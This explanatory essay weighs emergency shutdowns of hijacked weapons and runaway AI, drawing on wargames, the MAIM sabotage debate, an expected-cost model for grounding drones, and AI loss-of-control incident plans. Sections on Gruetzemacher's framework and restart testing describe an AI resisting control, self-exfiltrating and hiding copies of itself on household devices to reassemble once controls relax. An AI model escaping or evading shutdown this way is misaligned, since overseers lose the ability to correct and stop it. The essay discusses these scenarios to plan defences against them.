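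The teams that could disable the other side's weapons were more dangerous. In the harsher crisis, 43 teams wrote plans that included destroying or disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 relied on a cyberattack, and 19 of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical words, but players tended to trust the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability.

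Schneider and colleagues report that fear of losing control still led many vulnerable teams to predelegate or automate. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability would have let lower-level commanders launch a nuclear retaliation after a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off. It planned to tell the neighbour this, presumably as a deterrent. If the neighbour hadn't believed it, or had disrupted the network by accident, a reversible cyber operation could have started a nuclear war.

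The numbers for nuclear use are small; if the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is around six teams. The teams also had no live opponent, so nobody had to decide what to do as their weapons stopped working. The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, says the difficulty of secretly taking control of a nuclear command system "cannot be overstated".

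People might also be less restrained with drones. Players often explained that they wanted to avoid nuclear war almost no matter what. The general with ten drone launch sites has no such taboo against using drones, particularly if he has been using them for months. So the game is better evidence about overconfidence and delegation than about whether he would fire early.

### Do leaders mind losing a machine?

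In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg designed wargames to test whether the absence of a crew explains the difference in Russia's reactions.

One researcher recruited 28 people with military experience and split them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional state shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and, for the other three, a crewed plane of similar ability whose crew of four all died. None of the drone teams proposed military strikes, but all three of the other teams did.

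The drone teams still wanted to respond. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted fighter escorts for its next drones and threatened to strike if there was another attack. Six of the seven teams worried about unwanted escalation, so at least two of the teams that lost a crew recommended strikes despite this worry.

There were only seven teams, but the split is unlikely to be luck. If three teams were going to propose strikes whatever they had lost, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of giving the crewed plane to exactly those three. Lin-Greenberg says his survey experiment with military officers also supports the result.

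This gives the port's government a reason to think that disabling an uncrewed launcher is less provocative than killing the soldiers beside it. But in the games, a country lost one unarmed drone, not its main means of attack. Lin-Greenberg expects a stronger reaction if repeated losses seriously weaken a state's forces. Disabling all ten launch sites would weaken them that much in one night, even though nobody would be hurt.

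Survey experiments suggest that the method of attack matters too. In research published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks. Respondents were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after other attacks with the same effects. Schneider suggests that cyber operations may carry less emotional weight. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes weaker evidence from a survey of 800 people, who chose to limit escalation about 43% of the time. The result seemed to depend on the type of government involved.

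Members of the public answering a survey know exactly what the cyberattack did, and they know that nobody is about to attack them. A commander whose screens have just gone blank doesn't know what the cyberattack did and may assume that an attack is coming.

### Iran, June 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved air strikes on Iran in response, then called them off shortly before they were due. He said they would have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone.

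American news outlets, citing unnamed officials, reported that US Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers. The targets reportedly included systems that the Revolutionary Guards used to control rocket and missile launches. Iran's telecommunications minister said that American cyberattacks had failed. Nobody has published evidence settling whether any launcher stopped working, or for how long.

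The operation seems to have let Washington respond without killing anyone, and Iran didn't openly retaliate for it. That fits Lin-Greenberg's finding, and he uses the case as an example of restraint. But we can't tell how much of the calm came from the choice of a cyberattack and how much from Trump's public decision not to bomb. The wider conflict continued. In September, drones and missiles hit Saudi oil plants, and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. In January 2020, after an American strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iran's missile force as a whole was therefore working six months after Cyber Command's June operation against its launch computers.

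The 2019 case is therefore good evidence that a state can use a cyber operation as a low-level step in a graduated response. It provides little evidence on whether disabling weapons this way can replace destroying them.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

An AI project may worry rival states long before it produces a weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that controlled *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone, including itself. They therefore expect states to sabotage a rival's project before it gets that far. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

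Their example of a ladder has five levels:

- *Espionage* covers a developer's messages, staff devices and buildings.
- *Covert sabotage* includes stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training or making its chips fail more often.
- *Overt cyberattacks* hit data centres or the power plants that supply them, or delete code.
- *Physical attacks* hit the same targets with weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary.
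- *Broader hostilities* include large attacks on many data centres and threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that such threats are credible because a large data centre is hard to protect. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to agree on what each rung means, build data centres away from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also mention off switches that several states could use jointly.

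Critics doubt that a state could tell when to start escalating. A launched nuclear missile is unmistakable, but as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI advances gradually, and a state can take many small steps without clearly crossing a line. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute but not on its behalf, that without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

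Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state crosses a usable line when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. They expect superintelligence to come months or years after that, which would leave rivals time to act. They also say a threat can work without an exact line. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, though nobody has tested where that line is.

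That comparison is only a partial answer to the critics. Everyone would know if the American power grid went down, but a rival would find it much harder to tell from outside whether AIs were doing 70% of a laboratory's research or all of it. A state can deter others by keeping its response ambiguous, but it may strike too early or too late if it can't tell whether the act it wants to deter has happened.

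Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project, because developers can return to a copy of the model saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, he notes, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't halt them. He doubts that the threat of a delay will deter either side if each thinks the other could soon dominate it. States would then have to threaten wider harm, which would raise the risk of war.

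Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage doesn't have to stop a project to be useful. It would show how seriously a rival takes the danger and force the other side to spend money on protection instead of research. They also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who was responsible, because the risk of losing the project is enough to deter.

That last claim fits badly with the ladder. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert sabotage partly because training runs are so unpredictable that an attack can pass for an ordinary failure. But a developer who blames a bug hasn't received a warning. A covert attack can delay the project, but it's hard for the same attack to also send a message, as an open one can.

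Wildeford and Delaney worry that the victim of an open attack might retaliate. America's 2018 nuclear policy left room for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that critics are mostly describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed steps of escalation would make the race less volatile. They may be right about the source of the danger, but openly planning to attack data centres could still make it worse if states never agree on the inspections.

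Delaney wrote *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He puts rough numbers on the argument for the case in which the United States is ahead. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then do enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these personal guesses give about a 25% chance that all three happen. Delaney is more hopeful than Abecassis about unclear limits, because a state that starts with cyberattacks and minor sabotage can show where its limits are while there is still time to negotiate.

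Use-it-or-lose-it pressure also applies to AI projects. A developer who expects sabotage has a reason to finish sooner, hide the work or spread it over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. If a state fortifies one anyway and the AI project inside later goes wrong, even the project's owner may find it harder to switch off.

### Switching everything off at once

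A planner on the port's side will probably want to disable all ten launch sites at once. If the hackers start with one, the enemy may find the flaw they used and fix it everywhere else. Even if the hackers do nothing, a routine software update could close it at any time. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay have described this temptation to use a secret advantage, perhaps alongside ordinary forces, before it disappears.

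Forced shutdown can be a sound plan in the middle of a war. The launch sites are already sending drones at the port, so the enemy has fewer new attacks left to start. Turning the sites off for six hours could save the ships in the harbour tonight, and the government doesn't need to persuade anyone for that to work.

In a crisis before fighting starts, the same action looks like the beginning of an attack. The general can't tell whether his launchers will be off for an hour or for good, or whether bombers are on their way. He has good reason to fear further attacks, since 19 teams in the nuclear game planned to combine their cyberattack with other attacks. The government has also lost most of its bargaining power, because it can no longer threaten to disable launchers it has already disabled. It can offer to let them come back on, but the general may not believe the offer.

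The shutdown might also be incomplete. Suppose it has a 90% chance of working at each of ten sites, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which leaves about a 65% chance that at least one commander still has working launchers and knows that the others have just gone silent. If all ten sites depend on one central server, a single attack has a 90% chance of stopping everything, which makes it tempting. For this reason, Schneider expects highly centralised command networks to create the strongest incentives for deliberate escalation.

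The hackers may also disable more than they intended. Schneider describes *entanglement*, in which conventional and nuclear forces share sensors or communications. If the launch sites report through a network that also carries nuclear orders, an attack on it may make the enemy's leaders think that someone is trying to disarm them completely.

Cutting a command link can also leave frightened crews to decide alone. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iranian commanders said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors because of a communications problem, and had about ten seconds to decide. Nobody has shown that a cyberattack caused the problem, but an attack on a command network during a crisis could put many crews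 in that position at once.

A simultaneous shutdown in a crisis makes most sense if the government is nearly sure that the enemy will fire within minutes and that the shutdown will reach every launcher. The nuclear game suggests that leaders would overestimate the chance of reaching every launcher.

### Calming a cyber conflict

If the port's government does disable a launch site, it should tell the enemy what it has done and what it has left alone. That requires a channel that both sides already trust. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through the centres they use to prevent accidental nuclear war. The Obama administration used the channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the coming election. We don't know whether the warning changed Russia's behaviour, but Moscow knew who had sent it.

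A private message is often better than a public boast. Lin-Greenberg notes that leaders can disown or play down the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. The same is probably true of a launcher that stopped for an hour, as long as nobody publicizes it. If the government wants the raids to stop, it should let the enemy's leaders pretend they ended the raids for their own reasons.

The two sides could also promise to leave certain systems alone, starting with nuclear command and the sensors that warn of attack. Schneider and colleagues would welcome more shared rules, but they think restraint will be hard to achieve because so many of their players used the exploit when they had it. Neither side could easily check that the other was keeping its word, because an intruder who has promised to leave a network looks the same as one hiding in it.

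Steps that both sides can see are easier to trade. The enemy could stop its raids and move some launchers away from the coast, and the port's government could then let the disabled site come back online and send its own aircraft home. If one side cheats, the other will notice within hours and can stop complying too.

Each side can also reduce its own fears without an agreement. Schneider and colleagues recommend more resilient networks, with fewer central hubs and more routes between them. An enemy would then be less confident that it could disarm the network's owner in one attack, and the owner would have less reason to fire early. But Schneider warns that complicated networks make accidents more likely.

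If a government has ordered commanders or programmed machines to fire when they lose contact, it should withdraw that instruction before its engineers start removing an intruder from the network. The engineers may need to disconnect the launch sites, which could trigger a launch because the commanders or machines can't distinguish that disconnection from one caused by an attack.

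## How can the choice be made in time?

The port's duty officer may have less than a minute after the alarm to decide what to do with her own drones, while a government that wants to disable an enemy's launch sites may have days. She can't weigh all the arguments in that time, but her commanders can do much of the weighing in advance by calculating how likely it must be that the enemy controls the drones before a shutdown is better than a restriction.

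### A calculation for the port

The simplest version gives the officer two options while technicians check the program. She can shut the drones down, or she can restrict them so that they attack only targets she approves. The calculation needs six quantities, and all the values used here are invented:

- *p* is the chance that an enemy controls the program.
- *q* is the chance that the restriction fails to hold an enemy who controls it.
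- *H* is the harm the enemy then does with the drones.
- *r* is the chance of a raid before the technicians finish.
- *D* is the damage a raid does to a port without drones.
- *f* is the share of the drones' protection that the port loses under restriction, because the officer can't approve targets as fast as the program could.

Assume that a shutdown always works and that drones under enemy control protect nothing. A shutdown then costs *rD* on average, because the only danger left is a raid on an undefended port. A restriction costs

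*p*(*qH* + *rD*) + (1 − *p*)*frD*

The first half covers enemy control. The enemy may break the restriction and do harm *H*, and any raid finds the port undefended. The second half covers a sound program that protects the port less well than usual. Comparing the two costs and simplifying, a shutdown is better when

*pqH* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*rD*

The left side is the harm a shutdown prevents, and the right side is the protection it wastes if the program was sound. If the enemy controls the drones, they don't defend the port whichever option she picks, so raid damage in that case doesn't affect the comparison.

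Let *H* be 400 units of damage, *D* 100 and *f* 0.4. If *q* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.3, the left side is 100*p* and the right side is 18(1 − *p*). They are equal when *p* is 18/118, or about 15%. The table shows how far that threshold moves when one number changes.

| Situation | *q* | *r* | Shut down if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak lock, raid fairly likely | 0.25 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Strong lock, raid fairly likely | 0.05 | 0.3 | 47% |
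| Weak lock, quiet night | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.2% |

On a quiet night, the officer should ground the drones on even a slight suspicion of enemy control, because the port probably won't need them. If a raid is likely and the lock is strong, the officer should keep them flying until the chance of enemy control is nearly 50%. People who disagree about whether a shutdown should come first or last may be assuming different conditions.

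### What an alarm is worth

The officer also needs a value for *p*. Suppose that on an evening like this one, before any alarm, there is a 1% chance that an enemy has taken control. The alarm sounds 90% of the time when an enemy is in control and 2% of the time when none is. Out of 10,000 such evenings, an enemy is in control on 100, and the alarm sounds on 90 of those. It also sounds on 198 of the other 9,900. So 90 of the 288 alarms are real, and *p* is 31%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

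When *p* is 31%, she should shut the drones down if the lock is weak and restrict them if it is strong. But if the enemy can provoke false alarms, the alarm might sound on 20% of the evenings when nobody is in control. There would then be 1,980 false alarms for every 90 real ones, so *p* would be only 4%. With a raid fairly likely, she should then restrict the drones even if the lock is weak.

A second source of evidence can solve much of this problem. Suppose an independent radar shows a drone off its assigned route, which happens half the time under enemy control and 1% of the time otherwise. That raises *p* from 4% to 69%. If the radar shows every drone on its route, *p* falls to about 2%. The port may therefore gain more from a radar whose readings the intruder can't fake than from a slightly better alarm.

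### What the calculation leaves out

A shutdown can fail or take effect late. In April 2023, the onboard safety system of SpaceX's first full Starship rocket fired its destruct charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The calculation also ignores drones that crash during a shutdown, and losing them would leave the port weaker against later raids.

The calculation also treats the chance of a raid as fixed, although an enemy who sees the drones land may attack because of it. If a shutdown raised the chance of a raid from 30% to 50%, the threshold in the first row would rise from 15% to 32%, just above what the ordinary alarm supports. A restriction also lets the officer learn more and shut down later, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

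Other omissions favour a shutdown. *H* might grow while the technicians work, for example if an intruder uses the time to reach the backup server.

The program could also be compromised without being hostile. A spy who only reads the radar picture leaves the port's protection intact, so the officer should count spies in *p* only if they could also take control.

Nobody can know these numbers precisely, and the officer should not be doing algebra during a raid. The calculation is more useful months earlier, because it shows which numbers are worth measuring. For example, the port can estimate *q* by paying its own hackers to attack the lock.

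### Breakers for accidents, escalating steps for adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with a much larger emergency, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at extreme cost. Gruetzemacher bases the choice of response on whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

In an *accidental* case, people don't make the choice in time, such as when many programs react to one another faster than people can follow and use up a region's electricity. Breaking the links between the programs ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends quick-reset circuit breakers. In an *adversarial* case, where an AI deliberately resists control and adapts to what people do, he recommends a graduated response in which each harsher step is authorised by more senior officials. Every step stays in force until someone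 has verified that the threat is gone.

He sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt:

- *Class 0* stays within a single facility. It includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and automatic off switches.
- *Class 1* restricts important infrastructure. Authorities might shut down groups of data centres, cut parts of the network or recall autonomous machines.
- *Class 2* shuts down power and production over wide areas, and could harm billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water.

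Gruetzemacher would use a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. He generally rejects automatic breakers for Class 2 because one false alarm could be a catastrophe, but he makes an exception for an incident that has destroyed people's ability to give the order. A broken cable could accidentally trigger such a breaker, just as it could trigger a "cyber dead hand".

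Gruetzemacher's case for escalation is only partly convincing. An adversary's ability to adapt is a good reason to keep each step in force until someone has verified the result, but not to start with a mild step. He describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has escaped but hasn't yet made backup copies. Officials who begin with closer monitoring could miss that window. His Class 0 allows them to isolate the machine immediately, and they should do so in that situation.

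The better reason to escalate gradually is that the severe steps are so destructive. But if the threat is bad enough, comparing expected harms can justify even these steps on thin evidence. If a shutdown does one unit of harm and would certainly prevent 100, it is worth ordering whenever the probability of the threat is above 1%. Gruetzemacher would still demand extremely high confidence before Class 2. This may be wise, because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of such a threat from a 0.01% chance, and the shutdown might fail anyway.

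The port fits this framework awkwardly because its possible adversary is a human intruder, and the officer can't tell an intruder from a careless technician. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework and admits that he hasn't explained how to recognise which kind of incident is under way. However, the officer could start by quickly locking the weapons in either case, and she needs to know the difference mainly when she decides whether to unlock them.

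### Trading halts, reactors and power grids

Gruetzemacher compares his breakers with existing automatic stops. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% in a day. They halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. Pausing trading is fairly safe because shares, unlike aircraft in flight, don't need to be controlled during the pause.

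A published limit can also cause the rush it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced stock trading halts at falls of 5% and 7%. Prices hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme. Critics argued that investors had hurried to sell before the market closed. That would be the same use-it-or-lose-it pressure that a state faces when it expects to lose its missiles.

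But having no quick way to stop a system can be worse. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff tried to repair the system while it was running, and one attempted fix spread the fault from one server to all eight.

A nuclear reactor can shut down automatically by inserting control rods into its core, which is called a *scram*. This stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7% of its full-power output, so the reactor still needs cooling. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors scrammed correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

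A scram, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, is fast, but operators may then need hours or days to find the cause and restart the reactor. Stopping the program that directs drones leaves a similar problem, since any drones in flight still have to land.

Power grids automatically disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid cut off about 1.1 million customers after losing several generators, and they had power again within about 45 minutes. The same disturbance triggered a protective shutdown on some commuter trains near London. Drivers couldn't restart all of the trains because the designers hadn't made sure that they could undo the shutdown, and some passengers waited hours for a technician.

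Gruetzemacher wants a broken circuit breaker to leave the system disconnected. That is sensible for a data centre, but at the port an enemy could then disarm the drones by damaging the breaker.

### Emergency plans from RAND and Apollo Research

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. They want AI developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

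Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focus on limiting an AI before anything goes wrong, by restricting where people use it, which tools it can reach and what it may do with them. They consider scanning an army's old documents a lower-risk use and helping to choose military targets a high-stakes one. They would rule out direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits.

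Stix and colleagues also divide incidents by severity, but differently from Gruetzemacher. A *deviation* does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and does the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. These categories describe how an incident turns out, so an official can't use them to decide what to do in the first minute. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say when control was lost. They call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, but don't write one.

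Apollo's limits reduce the harm a hijacked program can do, which is *H* in the port's calculation. If hardware kept the drones from leaving the harbour and cut *H* from 400 to 100, the shutdown threshold in the first row would rise from 15% to 42%. RAND's drills would help the officer act before the situation changed.

Gruetzemacher adds that people should make shutdowns easier to survive, for instance with reserves of food and backup power, so that leaders will be willing to order them. At the port, guns and missiles could make a shutdown easier to survive. If they halved *D*, the threshold would fall to about 8%.

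Both plans were written for general-purpose AI, not hacked weapons. Their advice applies best where the port faces similar problems, as with drills and permissions.

### Authority, triggers and deadlines

A commander who has to ask permission to stop a weapon may get it too late. Leaders can authorize commanders in advance to stop a weapon, just as they can authorize them to fire it. Authorizing a stop in advance is usually safer than authorizing fire, though a mistaken shutdown can leave a port undefended.

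In a long-standing example from rocketry, a safety officer on an American launch range could destroy a rocket that left its permitted corridor. The officer didn't need to ask the rocket's owners or know why it had strayed.

People can check a good trigger, like that corridor, without first agreeing on an explanation. Players in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* had no clear triggers for when an AI incident became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. At the port, the trigger "two drones more than 200 metres off their assigned routes on the independent radar" would avoid the debate that "suspected compromise" would probably start.

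The Institute for Security and Technology, a US research group, has proposed a scale of warning levels for AI. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 0 as normal operation with no observed signs of lost control, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* defines the top level as one where the mechanisms of control are fundamentally compromised. Such a scale helps people describe a danger in the same terms, but it speeds up a response only if someone has assigned an action to each level. The institute's exercises in 2025 found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

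Each step also needs a deadline, or the officer may keep waiting for more evidence. She can use the calculation to estimate one. With the ordinary alarm, *p* is 31%, and if the other numbers stay the same, a restriction is better only while *q* is below about 10%. Suppose the port's own hackers break the weapons lock within 20 minutes in 10% of attempts. If landing takes five minutes, she should order the drones to land after 15 minutes unless the checks have cleared the program.

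A missing confirmation should count as a failed step. If the independent locks haven't confirmed within ten seconds that they are closed, the officer should move to the next step without waiting for an explanation. Otherwise, an intruder could delay her by blocking the confirmation.

Governments can prepare in the same way for systems outside their control. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that decision-makers short of time in a crisis shouldn't negotiate from scratch, and recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" arrangements beforehand. A government might agree with cloud companies now on whom to call, what evidence to send and how quickly the companies will disconnect a server. China is also interested in planning ahead. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes President Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for systems of "early risk warning and emergency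 response", and suggests using AI companies' tiered safety policies as a model.

### Automatic locks and human approval

These ideas point to a mixed rule, in which machines make the stops that people can easily undo and a person approves the ones that they can't. At the port, it might look like this:

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the weapons | Intrusion alarm | Circuit breaker | Officer reviews within one minute |
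| Land the drones | Lock unconfirmed, or radar shows drones off course | Duty officer | 15 minutes after the alarm, unless checks clear the program |
| Cut power in flight | Drone ignores the order to land and endangers people | Two officers, or one if the other doesn't answer | Five seconds for the second officer to answer |

The rule calls for fast action where mistakes do the least harm. If false alarms occur on 2% of evenings, the breaker will lock the weapons by mistake about seven times a year. The port can tolerate that if the crew unlocks them quickly, but it would not tolerate losing 40 drones in the sea that often.

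A reversible stop may still have permanent effects. If a false alarm locks the weapons as raiders cross the harbour, a ship may burn before the officer can unlock them. During a raid, the officer might therefore require a second source of evidence before the breaker locks the weapons.

Human approval can also come too late. A drone flying at 50 metres a second reaches a ferry 250 metres away in five seconds, the same time the rule allows for the second officer to answer. Since 2017, some American rockets have carried computers that automatically destroy the rocket if it leaves its corridor. Automatic destruction breaks the mixed rule because nobody can undo the explosion, but it is reasonable when sensors can measure the danger reliably and the rocket is worth much less than the people below.

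The port could make a similar exception over open water. If a drone's weapon lock has failed and the drone is heading for a ferry, a separate device could cut its power without human approval. The choice is harder to automate over a crowded quay, where the falling drone could kill people. The better test for automating a shutdown is whether waiting for a person would do more harm than a mistaken stop, which depends only partly on whether the stop can be reversed.

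Committees are better suited to decisions about drastic measures. Smith and colleagues had players act as the US president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. A group like that is right for deciding whether to recommend cutting off a region's power, but it can't supervise a weapons lock.

### Tests before restart

After a shutdown, the pressure to restart the system can be as strong as the pressure to stop it was. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days. The first time, an operator pressed the manual button at almost the same moment the automatic system should have acted, so nobody noticed the failure, and staff later restarted the reactor. The second time, an operator had to stop the reactor by hand, about half a minute late. US regulators then required nuclear plants to have a programme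 for reviewing unplanned shutdowns before restarting.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out similar conditions for AI. If an AI acts faster than its overseers can follow and causes losses, they should halt it, check everything it did in that period, repair the harm and change the design before it resumes. If they find they can no longer shut it down or return it to an earlier version, they should restore that ability before it does anything else that affects safety. At the port, this means testing the weapons locks before relaunching any drones.

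Gruetzemacher recommends restarting in a "safe mode" with limited functions. The port could launch one drone with its weapon locked, then a few more, much as OpenAI restarted its training in stages. These tests work well for accidental faults. If the drones make 100 test flights without a fault, the fault rate is probably below 3%.

Tests are much less useful for detecting the work of an intruder, who can leave instructions that stay inactive until the tests end. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that reads the news and reassembles the AI when people relax their controls. After an attack, a system therefore needs clean software and the flaw repaired, even if it behaves well in tests.

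Someone who isn't under pressure to resume operations should check this work. Apollo Research argues that a government agency should be able to require AI companies to make changes after an incident. The port is too small to have its own regulator, but a technician from another base could at least confirm that each drone has the right software.

A raid may begin before the technician has finished. Suppose the officer grounded the drones at *p* = 31% with a weak lock, when a raid was only 30% likely. Radar now shows raiders approaching, so *r* is 1, and the threshold for grounding rises from 15% to 37.5%, which is above *p*. If nothing else has changed, she should relaunch the drones with their weapons restricted, even though she was right to ground them ten minutes earlier. This works only if they landed intact and the crew can launch them before the raiders arrive.
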